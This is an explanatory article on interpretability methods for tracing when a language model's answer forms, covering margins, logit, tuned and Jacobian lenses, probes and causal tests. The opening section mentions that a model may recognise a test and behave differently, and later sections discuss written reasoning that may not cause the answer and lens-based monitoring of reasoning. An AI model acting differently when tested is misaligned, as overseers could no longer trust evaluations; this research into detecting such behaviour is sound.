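# Monitoring how decisions form inside language models with dataset trends, token-level readings and causal tests

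## How a language model reaches an answer and what counts as a decision forming

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. It computes each piece through a long series of arithmetic steps, and anyone with access to the model's internals can inspect every intermediate number. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, use this access to find out when an answer takes shape and what it depends on. Part of the motive is safety, since outputs alone would not reveal two possibilities described in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Two models with identical inputs and outputs can compute those outputs in very different ways, and a model may recognise a test and behave differently under it.

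### From a question to a score for every token

*The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) tested four open models on questions such as "What country is Aníbal Ponce a citizen of?" The reply is "Argentina". Llama-3.1-8B, one of the four, uses all 32 of its layers to get from the question to the reply.

Software first splits the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's older model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model looks up a vector for each token, which in Llama-3.1-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers, and then maintains one vector of that size at each token position. Each layer reads this vector and adds to it. Researchers call the vector the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is a state.

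A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: the last position in the prompt can draw on the position that holds "Ponce", though a position can never draw on text that comes after it. The feed-forward block (also called an MLP) then works on each position separately, transforming what is there and often retrieving stored facts. If $h_\ell$ stands for the state after layer $\ell$, and one leaves out some rescaling steps, then

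$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

In these equations, each module adds to the earlier state instead of overwriting it. The state after layer 20 is therefore the original token vector plus the outputs of twenty attention modules and twenty feed-forward blocks, and researchers can separate these contributions to see which part of the network supplied each one. For factual questions, earlier work that Rana summarises found that information about the relation (citizenship) reaches the last position of the prompt first, then information about the subject (Ponce), after which attention at that position extracts the answer.

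After the final layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the state at the last position into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}},$$

where $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The simplest way to produce text, greedy decoding, takes the token with the highest probability. The software appends it to the text and the model runs again for the next token.

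### A decision as a preference among stated answers

In everyday speech a decision involves deliberation and perhaps intent. The measurements here need much less than that. A decision, for this purpose, is a preference among a stated set of answers, computed from the model's own scores. The margin expresses it as a single number: the logit of an answer minus the logit of its strongest rival in the set. For an answer $a$ in a set $A$,

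$$m(a) = z_a - \max_{b \in A,\; b \neq a} z_b .$$

Suppose "Argentina" has a logit of 14, "Chile" has 12 and every other country has less. The margin of "Argentina" is then 2. Softmax divides the exponential of each logit by the same total, which cancels in the ratio of the two probabilities, so the margin equals the logarithm of that ratio. A margin of 2 gives "Argentina" about 88% of the two countries' combined probability. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a margin of 2 as its threshold for a clear preference.

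A margin can be large even when neither answer is likely to come next. For example, if a model is about to begin its reply with "Aníbal Ponce was", every country has a low probability as the next token. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by scoring whole continuations. They added up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a phrase such as "Verdict: yes", combined the different phrasings of the same answer, and took the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no". *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), a study of why models invent answers when they could decline, compares the highest logit among tokens that begin an answer with the highest among tokens that begin a refusal.

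All of these numbers depend on the answers and wordings the researcher chose. A longer phrasing tends to score lower because its score multiplies more token probabilities. Zhang and colleagues kept this effect because averaging over length would measure something else. They describe the result as a projection onto specified phrases and warn against treating it as a belief that exists apart from those phrases.

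### The correct answer, the coming answer and the answer ahead

The correct answer, the answer a model will give and the answer currently ahead in its internal computation are the same on an easy question but can differ on a harder one, so one is not a reliable stand-in for another.

Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, whether one sum was larger than another. It answered correctly 84.4% of the time. In every run where a preference had settled, the model's final answer matched the one that was ahead just before the verdict, whether or not it was correct. In eight runs, the model settled on a wrong answer an average of about 19 tokens before that answer could be read in the text.

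Rana's results support the same conclusion. For each answer a model gave, he averaged its internal states across all the questions that received that answer, then checked which average was closest to the state for a new question. Late in the network, the closest average matched the model's answer for 86% to 94% of questions. When he grouped the questions by their true answers instead, the closest average matched the true answer for only 61% to 75%. This kind of internal reading therefore predicts what the model will write, and it indicates the truth only to the extent that the model is right.

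The same gap appears after a model has answered. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes tests with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal states. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, the model's later choice to stand by its answer or abstain accounted for 58% of the variance in the output of a probe for that choice, while correctness accounted for only 3% of the variance in the output of a probe for correctness.

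The leading answer at a given moment can also differ from the model's final answer, especially while the model reasons in writing and names several candidates. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, looked at states just before Qwen3.5-4B wrote the name of a wrong candidate in a puzzle it went on to solve. From those states, they could recover the name about to appear 96.6% of the time and the final answer 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. In a different model, with different questions and a different reader, the final answer was easier to recover than the name about to appear, so the pattern does not always hold. Still, a reading that shows one candidate far ahead may reflect only the next word.

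### Two clocks

Decisions form on two clocks. One is depth: within a single pass, the margin can change from layer to layer. The other is position in the text, since each new token brings a new pass and possibly a new margin. A formula in *Hidden Commitment* (2026) has room for both. For two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, it takes

$$m_t^{(\ell)} = \log p^{(\ell)}(y_2 \mid \mathrm{prefix}_t) - \log p^{(\ell)}(y_1 \mid \mathrm{prefix}_t),$$

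where $p^{(\ell)}$ is the probability of an answer's first token as read from layer $\ell$, and $\mathrm{prefix}_t$ is the text up to position $t$. Hold $t$ still and vary $\ell$, and the result is a depth trajectory. Stay at one layer, usually the last, and move along $t$, and it is a text trajectory.

When a decision is tracked across a model's layers, the usual landmark is the onset layer, where the answer becomes readable by some stated criterion. Rana defined it as the layer where readability first gets halfway from chance to its peak. This was layer 15 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and between 47% and 71% of the way through the network across the four models. The onset layer depends heavily on the criterion. On the 30 items in the timing analysis of *Hidden Commitment*, the median onset was layer 4.5 by the token margin and layer 11 by a measure taken along one internal direction. A claim that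 a model "decided at layer 11" is therefore incomplete without the criterion used to choose the layer.

Commitment is the point in the text after which the model's preferred answer no longer changes. In one task, Zhang and colleagues asked whether the sum of four numbers was even and required a five-line reply with the verdict at the end. The verdict became readable after about 43 tokens on average. About 17 tokens before that, the model's preference had reached the threshold and stayed on the same answer. Commitment can only be confirmed once the reply is complete, because the preference could still flip before then. This is an obstacle for anyone who wants to act on the reading while the model is still writing.

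The architecture links a model's progress through its layers to its progress through the text. A layer can draw on earlier positions, but only on what the layers below it have already computed there. If a result first appears in layer 20 at one position, layer 10 at the next position cannot use it. Once the model writes the result as a token, that token enters at the first layer and every layer can use it. Written reasoning therefore gives a model more sequential steps of computation than a single pass allows. An answer that forms in late layers need not appear late in the text. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that answer probability was close to chance in early layers and often rose sharply near the last ones. This late rise was stronger in a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model than in a 7-billion-parameter one. The larger model's internal timing was also less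 closely matched to the point where the answer appeared in its written reasoning.

### Three scales of evidence

Researchers use three methods to study how a decision forms. They collect statistics over many inputs to find what usually happens, such as the layer at which most factual answers become readable. They examine a single state, often with a lens that turns it into scores over the vocabulary, to see what can be read from it. They also intervene on states to test what affects the answer, for example by activation patching, which replaces a state with its value from another prompt.

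The main distinction in *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) is between observing a network and intervening on it. Statistics and single readings are both observations, however many inputs or layers they cover. They can establish that an answer is decodable, meaning that a named reading method can recover it from a state, but not that the model uses what the method recovered. Later layers may never read the direction that carries the information, or a probe may have learned to compute the answer itself from other information in the state.

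A probe can recover information that a model barely uses. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies small models that process strings of nested brackets. Probes could recover how deeply a bracket was nested, even on strings unlike those in training, but deleting the directions the probes relied on had almost no effect on the models' behaviour. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches both ways in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes easily read the count from the states for the objects, but replacing those states had no effect. In the middle layers, probes recovered little, yet replacing the states flipped the prediction. An intervention alone can therefore show that a state matters without showing what information it carried.

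In Rana's language-model experiments with factual questions, his method already identified the model's answer for 28% to 35% of questions one layer before onset, compared with 6% to 8% when the answers were shuffled. He then shifted the model's states on wrongly answered questions towards the average state for the right answer. This corrected at most 1% of the answers when done before the onset layer, but 83% to 97% when done late in the network. Early shifts may fail because the answer reaches the last position only at onset and overrides anything added earlier, but Rana did not test this. He also cautions that a late shift is large and close to the output, so it may partly write in the answer directly. The difference between early and late results is therefore better evidence that the model uses these states than the high late figure alone.

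### Two meanings of faithfulness

"Faithfulness" has two meanings in this field. The first applies to the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) define it as the degree to which the stated reasoning is causally responsible for the final output. The second applies to a researcher's reading or explanation of the model, and refers to how well it matches the computation that produces the answer. Barez and colleagues propose to check this by comparing the importance that a method assigns to each component with the change that follows an intervention on that component.

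Suppose a model writes three paragraphs weighing "yes" against "no", but its margin has favoured "no" since the first line. If the reading of the margin is faithful, there is reason to doubt that the paragraphs produced the answer. If the reading is poor, the same pattern could appear in a model whose written reasoning entirely determined its answer, so the reading must be checked before it is used to judge the text. Even a sound reading would not show whether the reasoning mattered, because the model might have changed its answer had the reasoning gone another way. Zhang and colleagues expressly decline to infer from early commitment that written reasoning is unfaithful. Testing whether the reasoning mattered requires changing it, or the states behind it, and checking whether the answer changes.

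### Historical background

The founding methods date from 2020 to 2023. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, adapted a technique for separating a drug's direct effect from effects that pass through an intermediate variable, such as the aspirin patients take for a headache the drug causes. In a language model, they treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed these to 2.4% and 31.5%, which moved the difference in log probability between "she" and "he" from about 2.0 to −2.6. Vig and colleagues traced most of this change to relatively few components. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used causal tracing, which corrupts the subject of a factual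 prompt with noise and then restores single states. They found the decisive states at the subject's last token in the middle layers. The logit lens, introduced in August 2020 by a blogger known as nostalgebraist, applies the unembedding to states from intermediate layers. It proved unreliable on some models, and on GPT-Neo-2.7B it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. To address this, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, introduced a version that learns a separate translation for each layer.

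## Reading a single internal state as words

Researchers use a lens to read an internal state as words, because they cannot tell from the raw numbers whether the state favours "Argentina" or "Chile". The three most common lenses are the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens. All three end by applying the model's own unembedding, but they differ in what they do to the state first.

### The logit lens

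Since each layer only adds to the residual stream, the final state equals the state after layer $\ell$ plus whatever the later layers add:

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} u_k ,$$

where $u_k$ is the total that layer $k$ adds. The logit lens leaves out the sum and treats the intermediate state as if it were the final one:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

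Here $W_U$ is the unembedding and norm is the rescaling that the model applies to its final state. The method needs no training. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the Hugging Face website, describes the result as the prediction the model would make if the later layers made no further updates.

A toy model with a three-token vocabulary, two-number states and no normalisation illustrates the arithmetic. Its unembedding has one row per token: Paris (1, 1), Rome (2, 0) and Lyon (0, 1). We calculate a token's logit by multiplying its row by the state, entry by entry, and adding the products.

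| State | Paris | Rome | Lyon | Leader | Margin of Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), earlier layer | 3 | 4 | 1 | Rome | −1 |
| (1, 3), later layer | 4 | 2 | 3 | Paris | +1 |

After softmax, Rome has about 71% of the probability in the earlier state and Paris has about 67% in the later one. The layers in between added the vector (−1, 2). Multiplying that vector by the unembedding gives the change in each logit: +1 for Paris, −2 for Rome and +2 for Lyon. Paris overtook Rome mainly because Rome's logit fell. Lyon's logit rose more than Paris's, and Lyon became the second most likely token, which a list of top tokens would not show.

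Unlike the toy model, real models normalise the state. Many divide it by its root mean square, which is 1.58 for (2, 1) and 2.24 for (1, 3). Dividing by a positive number keeps the tokens in the same order but changes the margins, here from −1 to −0.63 and from +1 to +0.45, so raw and normalised margins are not comparable. The divisor also depends on the whole state, which makes a single layer's contribution to a logit harder to separate than in the toy model.

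### Why early layers read badly

The logit lens reads every layer as if it stored information in the final layer's coordinates. Suppose that an early layer of the toy model keeps its two numbers in the opposite order, as (3, 1), and a later layer swaps them back. The early state already holds everything needed for "Paris", but the logit lens gives Paris 4, Rome 6 and Lyon 1. Rome leads only because the lens reads the state in the wrong coordinates.

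*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this mismatch representational drift. Most of the evidence for it comes from the study that introduced the tuned lens, which *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises. The patterns in which a state's numbers vary together become less alike as more layers separate two states. Logit-lens readings also favour certain tokens regardless of the input, and the logit lens fails altogether on BLOOM and OPT, two families of open models.

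A failed reading can be recognised by the uncommon tokens it tends to return. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, sorted the top token at each layer by its frequency in English Wikipedia. In early layers, the logit lens mostly returned tokens outside the thousand most frequent, probably because there are tens of thousands of these tokens and a near-random reading will usually return one of them.

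### The tuned lens

The translation that the tuned lens learns for each layer is an affine map, made up of a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ on ordinary text until the lens's output is as close as possible to the model's final distribution at the same position. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

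$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $p$ is the final distribution and $q$ is the lens's. It is zero when the two agree. In the toy model, the distribution from (2, 1) is about 0.92 away from the one at (1, 3). If an early layer stores its numbers in swapped order, training can find the matrix that swaps them back. If $A_\ell$ is the identity matrix and $b_\ell$ is zero, the tuned lens is the same as the logit lens.

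The weakness is that training rewards any translation that predicts the model's eventual output, even one that ignores the internal state. Suppose the toy model usually outputs "Paris". If every entry of $A_\ell$ were zero and $b_\ell$ were (1, 3), the translator would give Paris 67% whatever the state contained. It could predict the output better than the logit lens while revealing nothing about the state.

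In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that removing $b_\ell$ from the tuned lens in the first third of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 made its readings almost identical to the logit lens's. The tuned lens's early advantage had come from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input.

Further into the network, the bias makes the tuned lens skip ahead to the answer. One of their prompts required the model to identify Mars before it could answer "red". From 38% of the way through the network onwards, the tuned lens ranked "red" first, with "Mars" lower down the list, if it appeared at all. An onset layer measured with a tuned lens may therefore be the depth at which a trained predictor can guess the answer, which may be before the model has worked it out.

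Gupta and colleagues interpret early tuned-lens readings differently, as statistical guesses that the model makes before it has gathered any context. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens were among the ten most common in the corpus, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. To check that the lens had not created this pattern, they first compared the average probability it gave each token with the average in the final layer, and the two matched. That check is weak, since a lens that ignored the state and always returned the average final distribution would also pass. They then retrained the lens with the training signal for the token "the" cut to a thousandth, and "the" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers. This is better evidence that the pattern comes from the states themselves, but removing $b_\ell$, as Gurnee and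 colleagues did on Claude, would be a more direct test.

The tuned lens has stronger support in the middle layers. Gupta and colleagues used it to estimate the layer at which a model has gathered the valid options for a multiple-choice question. They then tested the estimate without a lens, by transplanting states from a different task. In three of four models, the transplants began to override the options at about the predicted layer. The prediction failed for Llama3-8B, where words outside the permitted options, such as "neutral", ranked near the top.

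### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues published the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. It identifies which words a model would become more likely to say if an internal state changed slightly.

Imagine increasing one number in a state by a tiny amount, running the remaining layers and recording how much each number in the final state moves. Repeating this for every number in the original state gives a square table of rates of change, called a Jacobian. A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendencies with the particular use it is making of a concept at that moment. To isolate the general part, the researchers take an average:

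$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\mathrm{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The average covers the state's position $t$, every position $t'$ from $t$ onward, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, giving one matrix per layer. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens. In the toy model with swapped coordinates, the Jacobian is the matrix that swaps them back, so this lens also recovers "Paris". Computing the matrices takes many backward passes through the model, but each later reading needs only one extra matrix multiplication. In the researchers' tests, averaging over ten prompts was enough for this lens to beat the other two.

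Because the average includes later positions, the top words in a reading are those the state makes the model more likely to say now or later, even if they are implausible as the next token. In one demonstration, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung "crookedly". Partway through that word, the Jacobian lens ranked "orange" first across a range of layers, although the model never wrote it. In the last few layers, "edly", the rest of the word, ranked first instead.

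*J-Space* compares the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers, the logit lens showed continuations such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21, and the spider concept ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, before body parts such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it. The Jacobian lens made the intermediate step, "spider", readable about five layers earlier, though this is a single illustrative prompt.

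The Jacobian lens has an advantage over the logit lens partly because it corrects the coordinates, and probably also because it counts effects on later words. In the question "What country is Aníbal Ponce a citizen of?", the token after "Ponce" is "a". A model may retrieve several facts about Ponce at his name, before it needs any of them. The logit lens scores candidates for the next token, and "Argentina" would be an odd choice there. It would make sense a few words later, so the Jacobian lens has a better chance of showing it. In tests, versions of the Jacobian lens that count only effects on the current position appear to beat the logit lens just slightly, which fits this explanation.

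A Jacobian stays closer than the tuned lens to what a state holds at a given layer. The tuned lens is a trained translator, so if states about web-spinning animals usually lead to the answer "eight", it learns to output "eight" as soon as it detects such a state. A Jacobian describes the effect of a very small change, too small to set off the steps by which later layers turn "spider" into "eight".

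### Where the Jacobian lens works and what it can name

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, readings are informative from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. Several statistics change together at these boundaries. Before 38%, the scores look like noise and the top word changes almost at random from one position to the next. Between the two boundaries, a few words stand out and tend to persist across neighbouring positions. After 92%, the readings mostly show the next token.

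The early noise could mean that the first third of the model contains nothing that can be put into words, or that the lens cannot read what is there. To look for a change without relying on the lens, Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the state moved smoothly from one country to the other as they varied the blend. From about 38% depth, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. So something in the model does change near that depth, but the experiment does not rule out earlier content in a form the lens misses.

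A second limit is that every reading is a list of single tokens. "Blackmail" takes more than one token, so the lens can show only a fragment such as "black", and "photosynthesis" appears as "phot". *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that yield to a majority, works around this for longer names by looking up the first token of each main word and keeping the best rank among them. It discards tokens that two competing answers share, since a shared token could point to either answer.

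Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" to read whole words. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote passages that stop just before the word would appear. The researchers averaged the model's states at those endpoints and found the direction that best separates them from the states for other words. The lens recovers "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" intact. Like the tuned lens, however, it sometimes skips to the answer. Even in the final layer, it placed the model's next word among its top ten only 67% of the time.

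The list also doesn't show how the model relates the words to each other when, for example, "spider", "legs" and "eight" all score highly. It leaves out most of what a state holds. About 25 of the lens's word directions are typically active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the states beyond what random directions would explain.

### How the lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. In each prompt, the model had to work out a known word that appeared in neither the question nor the predicted output. They checked whether each lens ranked that word among its top tokens at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step questions and word associations, and larger for tasks such as translation, arithmetic and rhyme. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost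 nothing when the next token was a full stop or a line break.

The order was reversed for predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens was the most accurate at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was the least accurate, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. So the better lens depends on whether the aim is to predict the answer or to see the steps towards it. Swapping concepts along the Jacobian lens's directions changed the model's answers more often than swapping them along the other lenses' directions, which supports the claim that the Jacobian lens finds directions the model uses.

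A comparison on a different model found no such advantage. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) studied reasoning that does not appear in the written text. They asked DeepSeek V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" and inserted a row of dots before the answer. The dots carry no information, but each gives the model another position at which to compute. With the dots, accuracy rose from 31% to 61% on systems of equations and from 21% to 24% on these two-number sums.

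With the logit lens, the first atomic number was readable in the first few dots and the second further along. The sum appeared in late layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were still readable but the sum was nearly absent, ranking among the top two number tokens for 2.0% of wrong answers, compared with 21.7% of correct ones. So the model had retrieved the atomic numbers successfully but failed to add them.

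Brauer and colleagues then fitted a Jacobian lens to the same model, using 100 prompts, and applied both lenses to the 244 sums (out of 1,000) that the model had answered correctly with ten dots. The percentages show how often the right number ranked first among all number tokens, at the best combination of layer and position.

| Hidden number | Logit lens | Jacobian lens | Best layer for both |
|---|---|---|---|
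| First atomic number | 78.7% | 77.5% | 50 |
| Second atomic number | 57.8% | 59.8% | 51 |
| Sum | 88.5% | 88.1% | 59 |

The largest gap is two percentage points, or about five questions, and both lenses worked best at the same layers and positions. This is compatible with the results on Claude, because the best readings here came from the last fifth of the network, where the two lenses converge, and from ranking numbers only against other numbers. For late readings of this kind, the logit lens is good enough. The test is less informative about the middle layers, where the Jacobian lens had its clearest advantage.

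The same study shows that a reading can depend partly on the interpreter's own knowledge. To recover hidden values without knowing them in advance, the researchers pooled the logit-lens scores from all the dots, subtracted what was common to all questions, and gave the top 50 tokens to a second language model acting as a judge. For the two-number sums, the top two number tokens were the two hidden numbers for 35% of DeepSeek V3's correct answers. The judge recovered both numbers for 82%. When the researchers replaced the two true numbers in the list with random ones, the judge still named both in 39% of cases, probably because the list still contained the names of the elements and the judge knew their atomic numbers. The 82% therefore reflects both what the states contain and what the judge can infer.

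Brauer and colleagues also found that the information the model stored at the dots affected its answer. On sums with only one fact to retrieve, they copied the model's stored attention data for the dots from one question into another. The first question's answer then rose from rank 96 to rank 11, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

The choice of lens hardly affects some measurements. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when open models can explain closed ones, repeated its layer-by-layer analysis of yes/no questions with tuned lenses instead of the logit lens. The results barely changed on 100 test prompts, though this check used a single training run.

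### What the average Jacobian measures

The Jacobian lens uses one fixed matrix to stand in for many nonlinear layers. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, examined when this is reasonable. Let $f(h)$ be the average final state at the present and later positions, given a state $h$ at some layer. The best straight-line prediction of $f(h)$, in the sense of least squares, has the slope

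$$W^* = \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(h), h\big)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

If the states follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), a result known as Stein's lemma makes this slope equal to the average Jacobian:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_f(h)\big] = W^*.$$

A one-variable example shows what happens when the condition fails. Let $f(h) = h^3$, whose slope at any point is $3h^2$. If $h$ follows a standard bell curve, the average slope is 3 and the best-fitting line also has slope 3. If $h$ is always very close to −1 or +1, the average slope is still about 3. But $f(-1) = -1$ and $f(1) = 1$, so the best-fitting line has a slope of about 1, a third of the average local slope.

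Yan and colleagues found that the errors from curvature and from non-Gaussian states in Qwen3-8B were both largest in early layers and shrank towards the output. This offers a mathematical reason for the noisy early readings and makes it more plausible that the lens is failing there.

The lemma also complicates Gurnee and colleagues' distinction between the causal Jacobian lens and the correlational tuned lens. If states were Gaussian, an average of causal effects would equal a regression slope, which is computed from correlations alone. The two lenses would still differ, because the Jacobian lens includes later positions and has no constant term. In practice, states are not exactly Gaussian, and later outputs also depend on what is stored at other positions, which the Jacobian holds fixed and a regression does not. These departures seem to matter, because the template lens, which Gurnee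 and colleagues justify with the same lemma, still tends to skip to the answer.

Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the average. Some pairs link a position to itself or its near neighbours, which mainly helps predict the next token. Others involve a few positions that influence many later ones or draw on many earlier ones. When the team fitted the lens to only the strongest 20% of pairs, a hidden concept reached the top ten at an average of 22.1 combinations of layer and position per prompt across six tasks, up from 18.7. Two-step questions showed no gain, and keeping only the strongest 1% of pairs made the six-task average worse than before. The team tested one model and describes the work as in progress.

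### Using a lens to choose where to look

A long chain of thought has thousands of positions, each with dozens of layers, so training a probe for every combination is expensive. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, proposed using the Jacobian lens to narrow the search. They choose a set of words $V_s$ related to a topic $s$ and define the "loudness" of a state as the logarithm of the total probability the lens gives them:

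$$\mathrm{loudness}_s(h_\ell) = \log \sum_{v \in V_s} \mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell)_v .$$

If direction words such as "left" and "up" together receive 2% of the probability, the loudness for direction is log 0.02, or about −3.9.

They tested this on two models that reasoned about how to move through a grid with walls. At each position in the reasoning, they cut the text short and forced the model to choose a move, then trained probes to predict that move from the model's internal state. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe trained on loud positions was 80.0% accurate on other loud positions, 68.9% at positions chosen by the same measure with the logit lens, and 60.9% at random positions. Guessing among the four moves would give 25%. A probe trained on random positions also did best on the loud ones, so the advantage did not depend on the training data. The trend remained after the researchers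 excluded direction words such as "left" and their neighbours, so those words do not fully explain it.

Predicting the move from the Jacobian lens itself, by taking the direction word it ranked highest, was only 26.6% accurate on GPT-OSS-20B and 33.2% on the second model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The lens could indicate where information about the move was available but was poor at identifying the move. Someone monitoring a model therefore cannot conclude that a choice is absent from a state just because the lens does not identify it.

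The method is more useful for choosing positions than layers. In GPT-OSS-20B, the loudest layer was close to the best one for probing but not clearly better than a middle layer. The study covers a single environment. Results for a second topic, the layout of the grid, were inconclusive because even the probes could decode little about it.

### What a reading licenses

Suppose a Jacobian lens ranks "Argentina" first at layer 20, at the last position of the prompt. This supports the claim that "Argentina" can be decoded from that state with that lens. A full report would specify the text used to fit the lens and whether the word ranked first in the whole vocabulary or only among country names. Another lens may give a different word for the same state, even when the two lenses' average results match.

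The reading does not show what the model will answer. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for people outside the field, points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never reach the top of the list. If "Argentina" is missing from a reading, the layer may be too early for the lens, the name may span several tokens, or the model may store the information in a form the lens cannot express. If "Argentina" does appear, the next step is to change the state and see whether the answer changes.

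## Measuring how answers develop across whole datasets

A lens reading of one state cannot show whether a pattern is typical of the model or specific to the question. Researchers therefore take the same reading at every layer for hundreds or thousands of inputs and summarise the results. The summaries can show how deep in the network answers usually settle and for which kinds of question they settle late. They are easy to misread, because an average over many inputs can change across layers in a way that no single input does.

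### From single readings to a table of margins

The analysis starts with a table that has one row per input and one column per layer. Each cell holds a margin $m_{i,\ell}$, the lead that a lens gives to a chosen answer for input $i$ at layer $\ell$. In this invented example, a six-layer model answers four questions, and the chosen answer is the correct one.

| Question | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Last change of leader | Number of changes |
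|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | layer 2 | 1 |
| B | −2 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 4 | layer 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | layer 5 | 1 |
| D | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | layer 5 | 4 |
| Average | −0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2 | | |

The average curve and the spread between inputs come from the columns:

$$\bar m_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_{i,\ell}, \qquad s_\ell = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(m_{i,\ell}-\bar m_\ell\big)^2}.$$

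The other two statistics come from the rows. The number of changes counts how often the margin switches sign. The layer of the last change is the first layer from which the sign stays the same as in the final layer $L$:

$$\tau_i = \min\{\ell : \mathrm{sign}(m_{i,k}) = \mathrm{sign}(m_{i,L}) \text{ for all } k \ge \ell\}.$$

The average turns positive at layer 3, but none of the four answers settles there. At layer 6 the average is 2, which hides that the model gets question C wrong after favouring the correct answer for four layers.

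Question C would look different if the table followed the model's final answer instead of the correct one, because every row would end with a positive margin whether or not the answer was right. With more than two possible answers, recording which answer leads in each cell also helps, because the sign of the margin doesn't change when the lead passes from one rival to another.

The criterion matters as much for a dataset as for a single input. In an illustration by Barez and colleagues, a twelve-layer model predicts "C" after the sequence "A B C A B". That token enters the top 20 at layer 6 but doesn't rank first until the final layer.

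### The averaging trap

Suppose a measured quantity jumps from 0 to 1 in a single step on each of ten inputs, at layer 11 for the first, layer 12 for the second, and so on up to layer 20. The average then rises steadily by 0.1 per layer, from 0 at layer 10 to 1 at layer 20. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that the model builds up its answers gradually, even though each one forms abruptly.

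Ten inputs that each climb by 0.1 per layer would produce the same average curve as ten that jump from 0 to 1 at different layers. The values for individual inputs distinguish the two cases. At layer 15, five of the abrupt inputs are at 0 and five are at 1, so their standard deviation is 0.5. The gradual inputs are all at 0.5, so theirs is zero. The abrupt inputs also reach the halfway mark at ten different layers, while the gradual ones all reach it at layer 15. A study that reports an average curve should therefore also report the onset for each input.

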